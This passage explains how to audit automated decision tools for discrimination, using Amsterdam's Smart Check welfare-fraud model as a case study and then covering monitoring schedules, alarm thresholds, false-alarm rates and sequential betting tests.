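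Such traces can affect decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found race-related directions inside models whose decisions looked fair, and steering a model along them turned approvals into denials. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can also worsen others, so an auditor should rerun every comparison for every group after an edit.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

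In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that picks out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share justified.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a welfare model that used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Amsterdam trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. The city consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to remove some inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring everyone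 was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
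| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

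The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. On past applications, the gap between those groups almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

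The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, reporting that the final evaluation found apparently better performance and fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. An inconclusive result is plausible for the gender gap. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, a 22% higher rate for women would give a *z* of about 1.8, which is not statistically significant.

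In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Investigations probably increased because the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from earlier ones, or chance may have played a part. Either way, the test on past applications could not have revealed the reversal, because the city had adjusted the model until it looked fair on such data.

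For this reason an organisation should first run a repaired system on live cases without letting it affect anyone. Staff should check a random sample of the people it doesn't flag as well as those it does, or they won't know whom it missed. If the organisation sends a random share of cases through the old process over the same period, it can compare the two fairly.

Stopping also had a downside, because applicants went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Critics would have preferred a different project. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

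### Monitoring after the change

An organisation should repeat its tests before every change to the model, prompt, cut-off or source of applicants. It should also test on a regular schedule based on how many decisions it makes. Reliably detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40% takes 389 people in each group. An employer with 130 male and 130 female applicants a month should therefore plan a full test every three months, because monthly results would mostly reflect noise.

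Alarms work best with two levels, each with its own action and a person responsible for it. An impact ratio below 0.90 might trigger an investigation, and one clearly below 0.80 might stop the tool from rejecting anyone until the investigation ends. Some alarms need no demographic data. For instance, a daily count of flagged applications can reveal within weeks that a cut-off is too low.

Frequent testing causes false alarms, just as testing many jobs at once does. Twelve separate monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if the tool treats everyone alike. Pooling the data as they arrive only partly solves this, because an auditor who tests the growing total after each of ten equal batches still has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

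*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends sequential tests, which let an auditor look at the data at any time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In a simplified version, the auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and pairs each new male applicant with a new female one. The money grows by 20% if the tool advances only the man, shrinks by 20% if the tool advances only the woman, and otherwise stays the same.

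If both sexes have the same chance of advancing, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance that the money *ever* reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and raise the alarm at €20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, the money typically reaches €20 after about 300 pairs. This bet detects only bias against women, so the auditor needs a second bet to detect bias against men.

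The same approach can test whether a gap exceeds a set limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops such a test, with explicit stopping rules, and finds that results stay ambiguous when a system is close to the limit. A tool whose true impact ratio is 0.79 or 0.81 may run for years without clear evidence of whether it meets the four-fifths rule. The organisation should decide beforehand how long it will keep using a tool while the result is unclear.
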